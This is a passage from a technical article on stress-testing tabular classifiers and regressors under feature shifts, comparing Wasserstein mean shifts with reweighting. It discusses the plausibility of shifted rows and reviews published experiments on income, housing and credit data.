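High thresholds on an unbounded loss also require more data, because the estimate depends on the few rows with the largest losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove this for losses whose tails resemble those of a gamma distribution. If the losses have an exponential-like tail and a mean of 1, the estimation error with $n$ rows shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ for thresholds $r$ up to 2 and as $n^{-1/r}$ above that. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many rows at a threshold of 4, compared with 4 times as many at thresholds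 up to 2. No other estimator's error can shrink faster across all such losses.

Researchers still build tests that reweight the data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) picks the size of a shift at random from a range, reweights the observed rows to produce that shift, and computes a fairness measure on the reweighted data.

### Scores for single features

To find out which feature makes a model fragile, Blanchet and colleagues recompute the breaking shift for each feature, setting the transport cost of changing any other feature to infinity. A low score means a small change in that feature is enough to reach the threshold.

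Gupta and Rothenhäusler's version for single variables shifts the distribution of one variable and holds fixed the distribution of the others given that variable. If the share of older applicants rises, the added weight falls on the jobs and incomes that older applicants actually have. Blanchet and colleagues' version instead raises an applicant's age while keeping her job and income the same.

The feature scores still allow reweighting, so no feature can score higher than the size of the smallest shift that reaches the threshold by reweighting alone. That limit depends on how accurate the model already is.

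### Experiments on income, insurance and COVID-19

Blanchet and colleagues used three datasets. In ACS Income, which comes from the American Community Survey, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They used data on California residents and one-hot encoded most categorical features, giving each category a column that is 1 for rows in that category and 0 for all others. This produced 76 features. They trained on 2,000 rows and evaluated on another 2,000. In ACS Public Coverage, which has 42 features, the task is to predict whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. The third dataset covers 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil from early 2020 and has 29 features, and the task is to predict which patients died.

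They first compared three ways of training a small neural network. Standard training minimizes the average loss. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after an attacker has moved each row, subject to a penalty for moving it. Tilted training puts more weight on the rows with the highest losses. On the income data, both alternatives were clearly more stable than standard training. Adversarial training did best when the penalty for moving rows was low, and tilted training did best when the penalty for reweighting them was low. Results on the other two datasets were similar.

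This result is mostly a consistency check, because each method trained the network on something close to what the test measures. The adversarial objective contains the same search around each row as the dual problem, and the tilted objective contains the same logarithm of an average exponential. The threshold was also extreme, at a cross-entropy of 3.0. A model with that score typically gives the correct outcome a probability of about 5%, while a model that gave every outcome a probability of one half would score 0.69. Any lender would withdraw a model before its loss got that high, and the ranking might be different at a realistic threshold.

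The estimates varied most between runs when only reweighting was possible. Blanchet and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the sampled evaluation rows, because the estimates varied little when they kept those rows fixed.

For the feature scores, they counted errors, set the threshold at 40%, and used penalties of 1 for moving and 0.25 for reweighting. They concluded that logistic regression was less sensitive to its features than the neural network on income and COVID-19, but more sensitive on public coverage. They explain the first result by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler models. The accuracies in the conference version, *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024), suggest a simpler explanation. The table also shows the upper limit on the scores, calculated from those accuracies.

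| Task | Accuracy: network, logistic regression | Ceiling: network, logistic regression | Less sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 82%, 83% | 0.033, 0.037 | Logistic regression |
| Public coverage | 71%, 67% | 0.007, 0.003 | Neural network |
| COVID-19 deaths | 69%, 70% | 0.005, 0.006 | Logistic regression |

The less sensitive model was also more accurate every time. On public coverage, logistic regression was 7 points from the threshold, while the network was 11 points away. To compare how models respond to shifts, a tester could set the threshold a fixed number of points above each model's error rate.

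Both models were sensitive to age on the COVID-19 data, so Blanchet and colleagues checked the logistic regression by age group. It was very accurate for patients under 40 and for those 70 or over, but its macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to identifying survivors and identifying deaths, was low in both groups. The model mostly predicted that young patients would live and old ones would die, whatever their symptoms. Training a separate model for each age group raised the macro F1 score substantially in both groups. A breakdown of errors by age would have exposed the same weakness, but the feature scores gave the researchers a reason to check age.

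### The race finding and fractional indicators

In the best-known result, the race indicator for "American Indian" was the most sensitive feature for the neural network on the income data and the second most sensitive for logistic regression. It was also among the top five for both models on the public coverage data. *Stability Analysis via Distribution Perturbation* (Li, 2024) and *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts* (Liu, 2025) both present this sensitivity as a sign that the model focuses too much on the feature.

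The indicator should only be 0 or 1. But the criterion is defined for a convex space of rows, which contains every value between two permitted ones, and the published algorithm doesn't round values or keep them in range. Judging by the scores, fractional values seem to have occurred. If the column is coded as 0 and 1, a complete switch has a transport cost of 1 per unit of weight at the settings used, and more if the column is standardized. At the best $h$ for reweighting alone, about 0.28, no row is worth switching, so with complete switches only, every indicator would have scored 0.033 for the network. But Li's chart shows the five lowest scores on an axis that ends at 0.005.

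The test therefore seems to have produced fractional values in the "American Indian" column, which only allows 0 or 1. Even changing the value from 0 to 1 would have produced impossible rows, because the other race columns stayed fixed. A white person, for example, would have ended up in two race categories, when the variable puts each person in exactly one.

For logistic regression, such scores rank features by the size of their coefficients if the features can take any value. If the model's log-odds for a row are $s_i$ and the feature's coefficient is $\beta_j$, the prediction changes once the feature has moved by $|s_i|/|\beta_j|$, so a larger coefficient brings every row closer to the boundary. The ranking doesn't depend on how many people belong to the category or how likely the number is to change.

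Rare categories can easily get large coefficients by accident because few training rows constrain them. The network's other top-five features for income were indicators for adopted sons, chefs and cooks, grandchildren, and people living in institutions. Several of these groups are probably tiny in a sample of 2,000 workers. The ranking is reasonable evidence that both models put a lot of weight on the "American Indian" indicator, but weak evidence that a realistic change in the population's racial mix would make either model fail.

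Blanchet and colleagues support their reading with two further results. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. They don't name that group, so it may not be American Indians. If the group made up 1% of the 5,000 rows they used to test retraining, its accuracy would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Some group would also score lowest by chance even if the network were equally accurate for all of them.

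They also retrained the network against changes in the "American Indian" indicator alone. On both census datasets, this raised accuracy for the worst group more than retraining against changes in all the racial indicators did. This gain is the strongest evidence that the score is useful. But they didn't retrain against changes in any other single racial indicator, which might have worked as well.

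## Keeping shifted rows plausible

Nobody has a race indicator of 0.3, so a model's response to such a row doesn't show how it will treat real applicants. A shift can produce impossible rows even when it stays within a small Wasserstein radius. If a tester adds 0.01 to everyone's home-owner indicator, W2 is only 0.01, but every row is now invalid. Monteiro and Loubes argue that a Wasserstein limit keeps a test realistic because a shift within a small radius changes each feature only a little and so avoids implausible changes. Their mean shifts do change each feature only a little, since they move every row by exactly the radius, but this doesn't guarantee that the rows stay valid.

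A uniform shift keeps the covariances and the order of the rows, but it can break almost any other property of a column.

| Column | Before | After | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 85 | 115 | Out of range |
| Years of schooling | 12 | 12.4 | Not a whole number |
| Owns a home | 0 or 1 | 0.05 or 1.05 | Neither yes nor no |
| Capital gain | 0 | 1,000 | Nobody has a gain of zero any more |
| Total debt (mortgage 20,000, cards 10,000) | 30,000 | 35,000 | No longer the sum of its parts |

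The age of 115 comes from the earlier example, in which all five people's ages rise by 30 years at the top of Monteiro and Loubes's stress scale.

Capital gain, one of the features they stress, shows that the closest population can be the least realistic one. Suppose 92 people in 100 have no capital gain and the other eight have \$12,500 each, for a mean of \$1,000. To double the mean, the projection gives everybody another \$1,000, at a W2 of 1,000. Now all 92 non-investors have a gain of exactly \$1,000, and a decision tree that separates investors from the rest at any value below \$1,000 treats everyone as an investor. The mean would also double if the eight investors earned twice as much, or if eight more people had gains of \$12,500. Either is easier to believe, but both have a W2 of about 3,500. W2 favours many small moves over a few large ones, and in a column that is mostly zeros,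 small moves create values that nobody has. (W1 is 1,000 in all three cases.)

A few rows can also move much further than the radius, as explained in the first section. In a W2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$, at most a share $(\varepsilon/m)^2$ of the rows can move by $m$ or more. On standardized columns, a radius of 0.1 lets 1% of the rows move by one standard deviation, or 0.01% of them by ten. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, a move of ten standard deviations changes an age by 150 years. A worst-case search may move a few rows this far, whereas a mean shift moves every row by the same amount, which is never more than the radius.

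### What makes a row plausible

Security researchers have thought about impossible rows for longer than stress testers have, because a data check might catch an attacker who submits one. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and separated several requirements. A feasible row changes only features that can change, keeps every value in its permitted range and type, and respects the dependencies between features. A plausible row also looks coherent to someone who knows the field. An applicant's income might be within range and break no written rule, but still make no sense next to her job and expenses. Semantic preservation means the true outcome stays the same. Changing an applicant from employed to unemployed alters only one column, but a lender might then be right to reject her.

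Researchers check the easy requirements most often. Of the 53 studies, 38 enforced ranges or types, 33 protected features that an attacker can't change, and 28 dealt with dependencies between features. Only 13 did all three. Eleven considered plausibility and six semantic preservation.

Some researchers covered in the review question whether plausibility matters at all. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the view of Kireev and co-authors that a feasible row which achieves the attacker's aim is a threat even if it looks odd or its true outcome has changed. That's reasonable for attacks, but not for population tests. A stress tester needs rows that could turn up in next year's applications, because a row that no applicant will ever submit doesn't help her estimate next year's error rate.

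A tester also has to reconsider which features to hold fixed. In a dataset of loans from the online lender Lending Club, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) fixes the 19 features the lender controls, because a borrower can't edit them. When the population changes, however, these features can change too, because the lender sets them for each new applicant. If the lender calculates the interest rate from income and debt, a tester who shifts income and debt has to recalculate the rate as well.

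### Keeping ages below a limit

Monteiro and Loubes assume in their theory that the rows lie in a bounded region. Their dual problem restricts shifted rows to this region, but their formula for mean shifts allows any real values, so a shifted row can fall outside it. They describe a clipping step that keeps pixel values valid in images, but they don't describe one for tables.

Restricting the search is easy when the limit applies to one feature. If nobody may be older than 90, a row with age $y$ goes to

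$$x=\min\Big(y+\frac{\lambda}{2},\;90\Big),$$

and the tester raises $\lambda$ until the mean reaches the target. For the five ages 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85 and a target of 65, the step is 11.25 years instead of 10. Four people move the full step and the oldest stops at 90, after a move of 5 years. W2 is $\sqrt{(4\times 11.25^2+5^2)/5}$, or about 10.3, up from 10 without the limit.

It matters when the tester applies the limit. Correcting the impossible row after an ordinary shift misses the target.

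| Treatment of the 95-year-old | Ages | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 35, 50, 65, 80, 95 | 65 |
| Cut the age to 90 afterwards | 35, 50, 65, 80, 90 | 64 |
| Put the row back where it started | 35, 50, 65, 80, 85 | 63 |
| Delete the row | 35, 50, 65, 80 | 57.5 |
| Apply the limit during the search | 36.25, 51.25, 66.25, 81.25, 90 | 65 |

Deleting the row distorts the test most, since the rows that hit an upper limit have the highest values. A tester who deletes invalid rows and doesn't recalculate the mean might report a shift in the mean of ten years when the actual shift was two and a half.

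With the limit, the shift no longer preserves the spread or the covariances. The standard deviation of the ages falls from 21.2 to 19.5 because the oldest person reaches the limit and moves less than the others. At the top of the stress scale, where the target mean is 85, the ages become 70, 85, 90, 90 and 90. Each of these ages is possible, but no lender has a customer base with this mix of ages.

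### Whole numbers and categories

Suppose the tester adds 0.4 to everyone's years of schooling to raise the mean by 0.4. If a decision tree splits at 12.5, a person with 12 years now has 12.4 and stays on the same side. With a shift of 0.6, everyone with 12 years crosses at once. As the shift grows, the tester would see a flat curve and then a sudden jump, both caused by the fractional years.

In a real population, mean schooling would rise by 0.4 years if 40% of people had one more year. The projection, when restricted to whole years, also adds one year for 40% of people, because a second extra year for one person adds three times as much squared distance as a first extra year for someone else. W2 is then $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. Rounding after a uniform shift doesn't work, because a shift of 0.4 years rounds to zero and a shift of 0.6 rounds to a full year.

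Valid changes to a yes-or-no column also need a larger radius. To raise the share of home owners from 60% to 65%, the tester has to switch 5% of the rows, which gives a W2 of about 0.22. Adding 0.05 to every row would give a W2 of only 0.05, but the values would no longer be valid. The distance doesn't determine which people to switch, because every switch adds the same amount to it. The tester can choose the rows at random several times and check how much the model's response varies.

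One-hot columns distort the distance between rows when a categorical feature has more than two values. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, note that any switch between two categories has the same large Euclidean distance, while a numeric feature can move by any small amount. The switch turns one column off and another on, so its length is $\sqrt{2}$. On a scale where 15 years of age count as 1, changing someone's job adds as much distance as making her about 21 years older. A small limit on distance therefore rules out almost every change of category, and a limit large enough to allow one also allows very large numeric changes.

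A distance for mixed rows avoids fractional categories and lets the tester set the price of a switch. A simple version is

$$d\big((x,z),(x',z')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\#\{j: z_j\ne z'_j\},$$

where $x$ holds the numeric features, $z$ holds the categories, and $\kappa$ is the price of changing one category. A single price treats every change of job alike, whether from nurse to doctor or from nurse to retired. A tester with data on how often people switch could use a table of prices instead.

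These distances come from robust training. Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues note in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* (2022) that earlier work on robust logistic regression with Wasserstein balls could handle only numeric features. *It's All in the Mix* (2023) covers classification and regression with mixed features.

The number of category combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes it hard to check them all. Eight features with five categories each already give 390,625. Selvi and colleagues prove that the training problem can still be solved in polynomial time. This is possible because, in logistic regression, each category switch adds a fixed amount to the model's score. If all switches count equally toward the distance between rows, a search can rank them by how much they raise the loss and then check only the top one, the top two, and so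 on.

A tree ensemble has no such ranking, because the effect of a new job may depend on the region. A tester with black-box access can still limit how many features change in each row. Trying every change to at most two of the eight features takes 480 queries per row, which is feasible for a few thousand rows if the vendor doesn't charge much per query.

### Prices for numeric moves

Putting numeric columns on a common scale is the minimum, and it makes the radius easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the shifted rows any more valid. For a mean shift it doesn't even change them, because the smallest shift that raises the mean age by a given amount still adds the same number of years to everyone.

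The weights on squared changes in each feature matter when one target involves several features. If a tester wants the sum of mortgage and card debt to rise by \$3,000 on average, and card debt has twice the weight of mortgage debt, the projection adds \$2,000 to everybody's mortgage and \$1,000 to their card debt.

*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) weights each feature in the distance and suggests choosing the weights to reflect how sensitive the model is to that feature. That may suit training, but a stress test would then allow different shifts for different models, so their results at the same radius wouldn't be comparable. A lender would do better to base the weights on how much each feature has varied from year to year.

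Giving a feature infinite weight in the distance between rows keeps it fixed. Blanchet and colleagues did this to hold outcomes and other features in place, and a lender could do the same for a column such as country of birth. But freezing one feature while moving a related one can make a row implausible. If the tester lowers everyone's age by ten years and freezes the length of employment, a 30-year-old who has worked for 12 years becomes a 20-year-old who started work at the age of eight.

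Correlated features can move together instead, if the distance takes their correlations into account. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the numeric features, and let the squared distance between rows be

$$d(x,y)^2=(x-y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-y).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, under which a move is cheap if it follows the usual pattern of the data. Suppose the mean of the first feature has to rise by $\Delta$. The same derivation as for an ordinary mean shift now moves every feature $j$ by

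$$\Delta\,\frac{\Sigma_{j1}}{\Sigma_{11}},$$

the change that a linear regression on the first feature would predict. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, incomes have one of \$20,000, and their correlation is 0.3, raising the mean age by 10 years also raises every income by \$4,000. Under the plain distance, incomes stay as they were, so the test would be full of older people on younger people's pay.

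This distance also preserves exact linear rules. If total debt is always the sum of mortgage and card debt, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, but the tester can leave out the total, shift the other columns, and then recompute the total. The result is the same whichever of the three columns she leaves out.

Shifting rows using $\Sigma$ keeps them plausible only if the columns are related roughly linearly. Incomes tend to rise with age and then drop at retirement, so giving a 60-year-old ten more years and \$4,000 more income is probably wrong. If the table has a column for being retired and the tester includes it in $\Sigma$, the shift raises that column by a fraction in every row, although a person is either retired or not. The tester therefore also needs the rules for whole numbers and categories, and the simple formula no longer holds once they are added.

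### Rules between columns

Some rules are exact because a computer calculates one column from others. A debt-to-income ratio, for example, complicates the test that Monteiro and Loubes propose. An applicant who earns \$4,000 a month and pays \$800 on her debts has a ratio of 20%. If the tester changes only the ratio to 30%, the row becomes inconsistent. He can fix it by raising her payments to \$1,200 or lowering her income to about \$2,670. Higher payments would represent a borrowing boom and lower income a recession, and a model that uses income as well as the ratio may respond quite differently to the two. It's safest to change the raw application data and recalculate the other columns with the lender's code.

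For other rules, Simonetto and colleagues combine repair, penalties and rejection. TabularBench, a benchmark for pointwise attacks, uses CAA, the two-part attack in the loan experiments described earlier. In the gradient part, a repair step restores some of the rules after each move, and a penalty for each relation the row violates is subtracted from the loss. The evolutionary part tries to reduce three quantities at once: the model's score for the correct answer, the distance from the original row, and the total violation. An attack counts as successful only if the model misclassifies the final row and the row satisfies every rule.

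The work of writing rules for plausible rows varies greatly between datasets. The benchmark's credit data have nine non-linear rules for 28 features, while its botnet traffic data have 360 linear rules for 756 features. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 19 studies enforced dependencies explicitly. Most of those used handwritten rules, and a few extracted rules automatically from the data. A list of rules lets impossible rows through if it is incomplete and removes possible ones if it is too strict.

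Overly strict rules are a particular risk for stress tests. Simonetto and colleagues limit each credit feature to the range seen in the training set, which suits an attack that tries to look ordinary. But a lender that has never had an applicant with a debt ratio above 60% may want to know what happens at 70%, and these limits would rule out that test. Testers should separate limits that follow from the meaning of a column, such as a minimum age for borrowers, from limits that only describe past data.

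### How invalid rows distort results

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured the effect of ignoring validity. They ran black-box attacks on a CatBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees, that detects network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical features. They used 1,000 rows and ran the attacks with and without a repair step, which rounded whole-number features and, within each categorical feature, set the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0.

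| Attack | Predictions changed, no repair | Predictions changed, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |

Without repair, the HopSkipJump attack put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Silva and colleagues conclude that conventional tests may overestimate a model's vulnerability, whereas Simonetto and colleagues conclude that ignoring the rules for valid data overestimates robustness.

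Invalid rows can make a model look too weak or too strong, depending on how the tester handles them. Counting them as successful attacks makes the model look too weak, while discarding them makes it look too strong, because part of the attack's search went to rows that don't count. Both cases appear in the results of Silva and colleagues, who also compute a robustness score from 0 to 100 that gives very little weight to rows far from the original. The model's worst-case score was 73 under the attacks without repair and 13 under those designed or adapted for tables.

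Another attack in their experiment suggests that even the 81.8% didn't overstate the model's fragility. A2PM, which changes numeric features within observed intervals and swaps whole categories, changed 89.2% of the predictions while following the rules they had specified. The invalid rows were still a poor test, because nobody could have inferred from them which realistic changes would cause errors.

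The paper's scoring system penalizes an invalid row only when its distance from the original row exceeds a threshold, so a home-owner indicator of 0.01 would probably pass. This gap would matter for mean shifts. The paper also leaves rules between features to future work and tests only one model on one dataset.

A tester can't correct for invalid rows by adjusting the final figure. For neural networks with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between accuracy under unrestricted attacks and accuracy under attacks that followed the rules. Invalid rows could therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores. All of this evidence comes from pointwise attacks, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for population shifts. A mean shift is gentler than HopSkipJump, but it can make every row invalid at once.

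### Learned models of the data

Nobody can list every pattern that makes an application look normal, but a generative model can learn some of them from examples. He et al. use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and then uses a decoder to reconstruct the row from the code. Their attack changes the code instead of the row, and the decoder turns the new code into a complete row with a single category in each categorical column. A small change to the code is meant to produce another row that resembles the data.

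On the Adult income data, two standard gradient attacks each fooled a small neural network on 95.8% of 500 rows, but 78.2% of the altered rows were outliers. The attack by He and colleagues fooled the network on only 51.0% of rows, but only 16.5% of its altered rows were outliers. They estimate that 42.6% of its attempts both fooled the network and stayed within the data distribution, compared with 20.8% for the standard attacks.

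These figures favour the paper's method somewhat, because the paper measures outliers by distance in the latent space of the same autoencoder that the method uses. The cutoff is also doubtful. The paper's formula compares the Mahalanobis distance with a chi-squared value meant for the squared distance. With 16 latent dimensions, the cutoff would then be about 26 when it should be about 5, so only extremely unusual rows would count as outliers. If the code follows the formula, all the outlier rates are too low.

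The autoencoder alone does not keep shifted rows plausible. Another attack on the same latent codes, using a standard gradient method, produced 79.4% outliers on the Adult data. On two of the six datasets, one on electricity prices and one on handwritten digits, the standard attacks produced almost no outliers, so the autoencoder had little to fix.

The autoencoder also needs plenty of data. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 rows, it reconstructed only about 74% of the categories correctly, and the attack fooled the network on 9.4% of the rows it tried. A lender who passed its applicants through this autoencoder would change about a quarter of their categories before applying any stress. To separate the effect of the shift from that of poor reconstruction, the tester should compare the tested model's predictions on shifted rows with its predictions on unshifted rows that have also gone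 through the autoencoder.

Other generative models break rules too. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite Stoian and co-authors' finding that up to 99% of the rows from such models violated the data's constraints. A learned model may therefore still need explicit rules. It may also make a shifted population look more like the training data. If few applicants in that data were over 80, the decoder had few examples from which to learn what their applications look like.

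### Reweighting real rows

The most reliable way to get possible rows is to use only rows that exist. The entropic method of Bachoc and colleagues applies the exponential tilt from the previous section to a feature instead of the loss. To raise the mean of a feature with values $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it gives row $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\lambda x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda x_j}},$$

and the tester adjusts $\lambda$ until the weighted mean is right.

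For the five ages and a target of 65, the weights change from 20% each to 8.8%, 12.5%, 17.7%, 25.2% and 35.8%. Nobody's age changes, but the 85-year-old now counts for almost twice as much. The W2 distance from the original population is about 12.4, compared with 10 for the uniform shift, because mass has to move the full distance from one observed age to the next.

Reweighting has two advantages besides validity. The older applicants' rows already contain their own jobs, incomes and debts, so the tester doesn't have to guess how these change with age. Each row also keeps the outcome that the lender observed, so the tester can compute a real error rate for the older population, provided that applicants of a given age stay the same in other respects.

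Besides being unable to reach anything new, the method becomes unreliable well before it gets to the edge of the data. For a mean age of 80, the 85-year-old would need a weight of about 75%. Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are equal. It's about 4.1 for a mean of 65 and 1.7 for a mean of 80. At that point the test mostly shows how the model treats one 85-year-old, and a typing error in his record could determine the result. A larger test set helps, but with an extreme target most of the weight still falls on relatively few rows.

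A lender that expects customers like its present ones but moderately older should therefore reweight. A lender worried about debt levels it has never seen has to move rows and accept that some of them may be wrong. The tester could also combine the two methods by reweighting until the effective sample size falls to, say, half the number of rows, and then moving the reweighted rows to produce the rest of the shift. The next section compares the two methods' curves on the same data.

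### Checks to report

The simplest check is to measure the share of rows that break at least one rule, and the share that break each rule. Measuring the unshifted data first gives a baseline, because real tables contain errors too. For a one-hot encoded feature, counting the non-zero entries can also reveal invalid rows. Silva and colleagues noticed that HopSkipJump had produced over 8,000 non-zero entries in the columns of one categorical feature, when 1,000 valid rows can have only 1,000.

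If any rows are invalid, the tester should report the model's results separately for valid and invalid rows. Suppose a shift in capital gain changes 10% of the predictions, almost all of them for people who had no gain before. The lender would then know that the result depends on non-investors acquiring small gains, and could decide whether that matters.

Repairs and deletions change the target that the table meets, so a report should also state the target that the final table meets. It should give the largest move and the 99th percentile of the moves alongside the W2 distance. For a reweighted population, it should give the effective sample size instead of these two figures.

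Rules can't catch every odd combination, so it helps to measure how far each shifted row is from the nearest real one. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one study that used this distance to argue that its altered rows were plausible. The unshifted test rows provide a baseline. If 5% of them are more than 0.8 from their nearest training row, the tester can report the share of shifted rows that are also beyond 0.8. A high share doesn't prove that the rows are impossible, because the tester may have deliberately created rows where there are no data, but someone who knows the lender's customers should read a sample of those rows before anyone acts on the result.

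## What feature shifts show about a fixed model

Once the tester has a shifted table, she runs the model on it and gets a column of new predictions. Monteiro and Loubes reduce that column to a few numbers. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, they compute the share of positive predictions, $S$, and the share of predictions that the shift left unchanged, $U$:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i'),\qquad U=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i: f(x_i')=f(x_i)\}.$$

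Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is a row and $x_i'$ is the same row after the shift. For a regression model, they compute the mean and variance of the outputs:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i'),\qquad V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i')-M\big)^2.$$

The share of positive predictions, $S$, can stay the same even when a shift changes many individual predictions. Suppose a model approves 300 of 1,000 applicants, and after the shift it approves 60 people it had rejected and rejects 60 it had approved. $S$ is still 30%, but the share of changed predictions, $U$, is 12%. $S$ can never change by more than $U$, so a tester who reports only $S$ may miss most of the response. Both are needed because $U$ doesn't show the direction of the response.

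For a mean shift, the change in $S$ or $M$ is a quantity that statisticians already use. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, define the forward marginal effect as the change in a model's output when one feature of one row rises by a step $h$. Averaged over the rows, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i+h\,e_j)-f(x_i)\big],$$

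where $e_j$ is 1 for the stressed feature and 0 for all others. A mean shift of $h$ changes the average prediction by exactly this amount. The Wasserstein distance adds a reason for moving every row by the same step, which is that no other population with the new mean is closer.

Scholbeck and colleagues advise against summarizing a non-linear model by this average, because effects with opposite signs can cancel and make a feature appear to have no influence. Instead, they fit a regression tree to the individual changes to divide the rows into groups that respond similarly. For example, a lender might find that adding ten years to applicants' ages raises approvals among those under 40 and lowers them among those over 60, even though the average effect is near zero.

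### Outcomes that nobody observed

Accuracy is missing from the list because moved rows have no observed outcomes. Keeping the old outcomes, as Blanchet and colleagues did, makes sense for an attack. A fraudster who inflates her income on the form, for example, is as likely to default as before. *Machine learning adversarial attacks using partial sinkhorn optimization* likewise gives its attacker a "label-preserving" transport budget.

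When the population really changes, scoring models against the original outcomes can reverse their ranking. Suppose 20 of 100 people earn more than \$50,000, and 15 others would too if everyone had four more years of schooling. Model A is right about everyone before and after that change. Model B ignores schooling, so it is right about everyone before the change but wrong about those 15 people afterward. If the original outcomes were kept after the change, Model A would be marked wrong about the 15 and Model B right about everyone.

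| | Errors, old outcomes carried over | Errors, true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 15 |

The old outcomes are wrong here because they keep the number of high earners fixed even though features that predict income have changed. Under a covariate shift, people at each level of schooling have the same chance of a high income as before, so if schooling rises, the number of high earners has to rise too.

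For a classifier with two classes, the carried-over error rate also adds little information beyond $U$. It equals the old error rate, plus the share of rows whose predictions went from right to wrong, minus the share whose predictions went from wrong to right. If the old error rate was near zero, the carried-over rate is close to the share of changed predictions.

### Predicted incomes

Monteiro and Loubes ran their main tabular experiment on Adult Income, a dataset drawn from the US census with 48,842 rows and 14 features. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. They trained four types of model on 80% of the rows, including gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent within each income class). They then shifted the remaining 9,769 rows to 21 stress levels for each feature.

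More education, longer working hours and larger capital gains all led to more predictions of a high income. For naive Bayes, capital gain had the strongest effect. The share of predicted high incomes rose with mean age, then levelled off.

They also raised education and hours together for gradient boosting and found a positive joint influence. The two features reinforce each other only if their joint influence exceeds the sum of their separate influences. If education alone adds 5 points to the share and hours alone add 4, only a joint rise of more than 9 points would show that long hours count for more among the educated.

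The flat part of the age curve could mean that the models learned that income stops rising in middle age, or it could come from the way trees extrapolate. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a single feature between −5 and 5, with an outcome equal to the square of the feature plus noise, and then raised the feature by 1 in every row. Rows that started above 4 landed outside the training range, and their effects became erratic. Between 4.5 and 5.5, the true outcome rises from 20.25 to 30.25. At 5.5, a forest gives the same prediction as for the highest feature values in its training data, about 25, so it would capture only about half of that rise. A tree model likewise gives a 105-year-old the same prediction as the oldest people in its training data. The tester can tell the two explanations apart by plotting the curve again without the rows that left the training range.

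To measure stability, Monteiro and Loubes shifted age and education and counted how many predictions changed. For each feature, shifts in either direction changed nearly 10% of the labels, which they take as confirmation that both features are highly relevant to the model. But the largest shifts moved everyone's age by roughly 20 years and left nine in ten predictions unchanged, so the same figure could support the claim that the model is rather stable. They report this figure only for age and education, so neither can be compared with a weak feature.

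### House prices

Each of the 506 rows in Boston Housing describes an area in or around Boston, and the task is to predict the typical house price there. Monteiro and Loubes trained gradient boosting and a random forest on 80% of the rows, which left only about 100 to shift. They stressed five features: the number of rooms, the percentage of residents with "lower status" (the dataset's term), the distance to employment centres, the crime rate and the concentration of nitric oxides.

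The first two features had the most influence on the average predicted price, and the curves for the other three were almost flat. More rooms raised the price. The paper says that the status feature has the opposite influence, but also that lower values of it decrease the price. These statements can't both be true. An earlier experiment by Bachoc and colleagues supports the first one. They reweighted the same dataset and looked at a random forest's predictions halfway along the stress scale in each direction.

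| Feature | Mean lowered | Mean raised |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | −\$3,000 | +\$6,800 |
| Lower-status residents | +\$5,100 | −\$5,260 |

An extra room seems to matter more in areas where houses are already large. A single importance score for the feature would hide that difference.

Shifting the distance to employment centres barely changed the average predicted price, but it did change the variance. Predicted prices varied a lot when Monteiro and Loubes moved every area closer to the centres, and less when they moved every area further out. They read the variance as a measure of stability, but a change in variance under a mean shift shows that the effect of distance differs between areas, not that the predictions have become less reliable. The effect can differ because it isn't linear or because it depends on another feature. In a linear model, the shift would add the same amount to every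 prediction and the variance wouldn't change.

### The same data, reweighted

Loubes also co-wrote the earlier paper on the entropic method, which reweights observed rows instead of moving them. In it, Bachoc and colleagues wrote that running a model on rows with one artificially increased feature is "not a desirable solution", because it ignores correlations and may create outliers. A Wasserstein mean shift produces exactly such rows. Monteiro and Loubes defend new rows as a richer way to explore what a model does, and say the projection ensures that the new distribution isn't an outlier. But it doesn't ensure that the individual rows are possible, as the previous section showed.

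Shifting ages and reweighting rows can give very different results even when all the rows are valid. Suppose a model ignores age and approves anyone with enough savings. Of the same five people aged 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85, only the two oldest have enough, so it approves 40%. Adding ten years to every age leaves the approval rate at 40%. Reweighting to the same mean age of 65 raises it to 61%, because the two oldest then have 61% of the weight.

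The shift correctly shows that the model doesn't use age, so a lender should look at it when checking whether a vendor's model relies on age. The reweighted figure is the better forecast if the lender's next customers are older and have the savings typical of their age. A lender planning for an ageing customer base should therefore look at the reweighted curve first.

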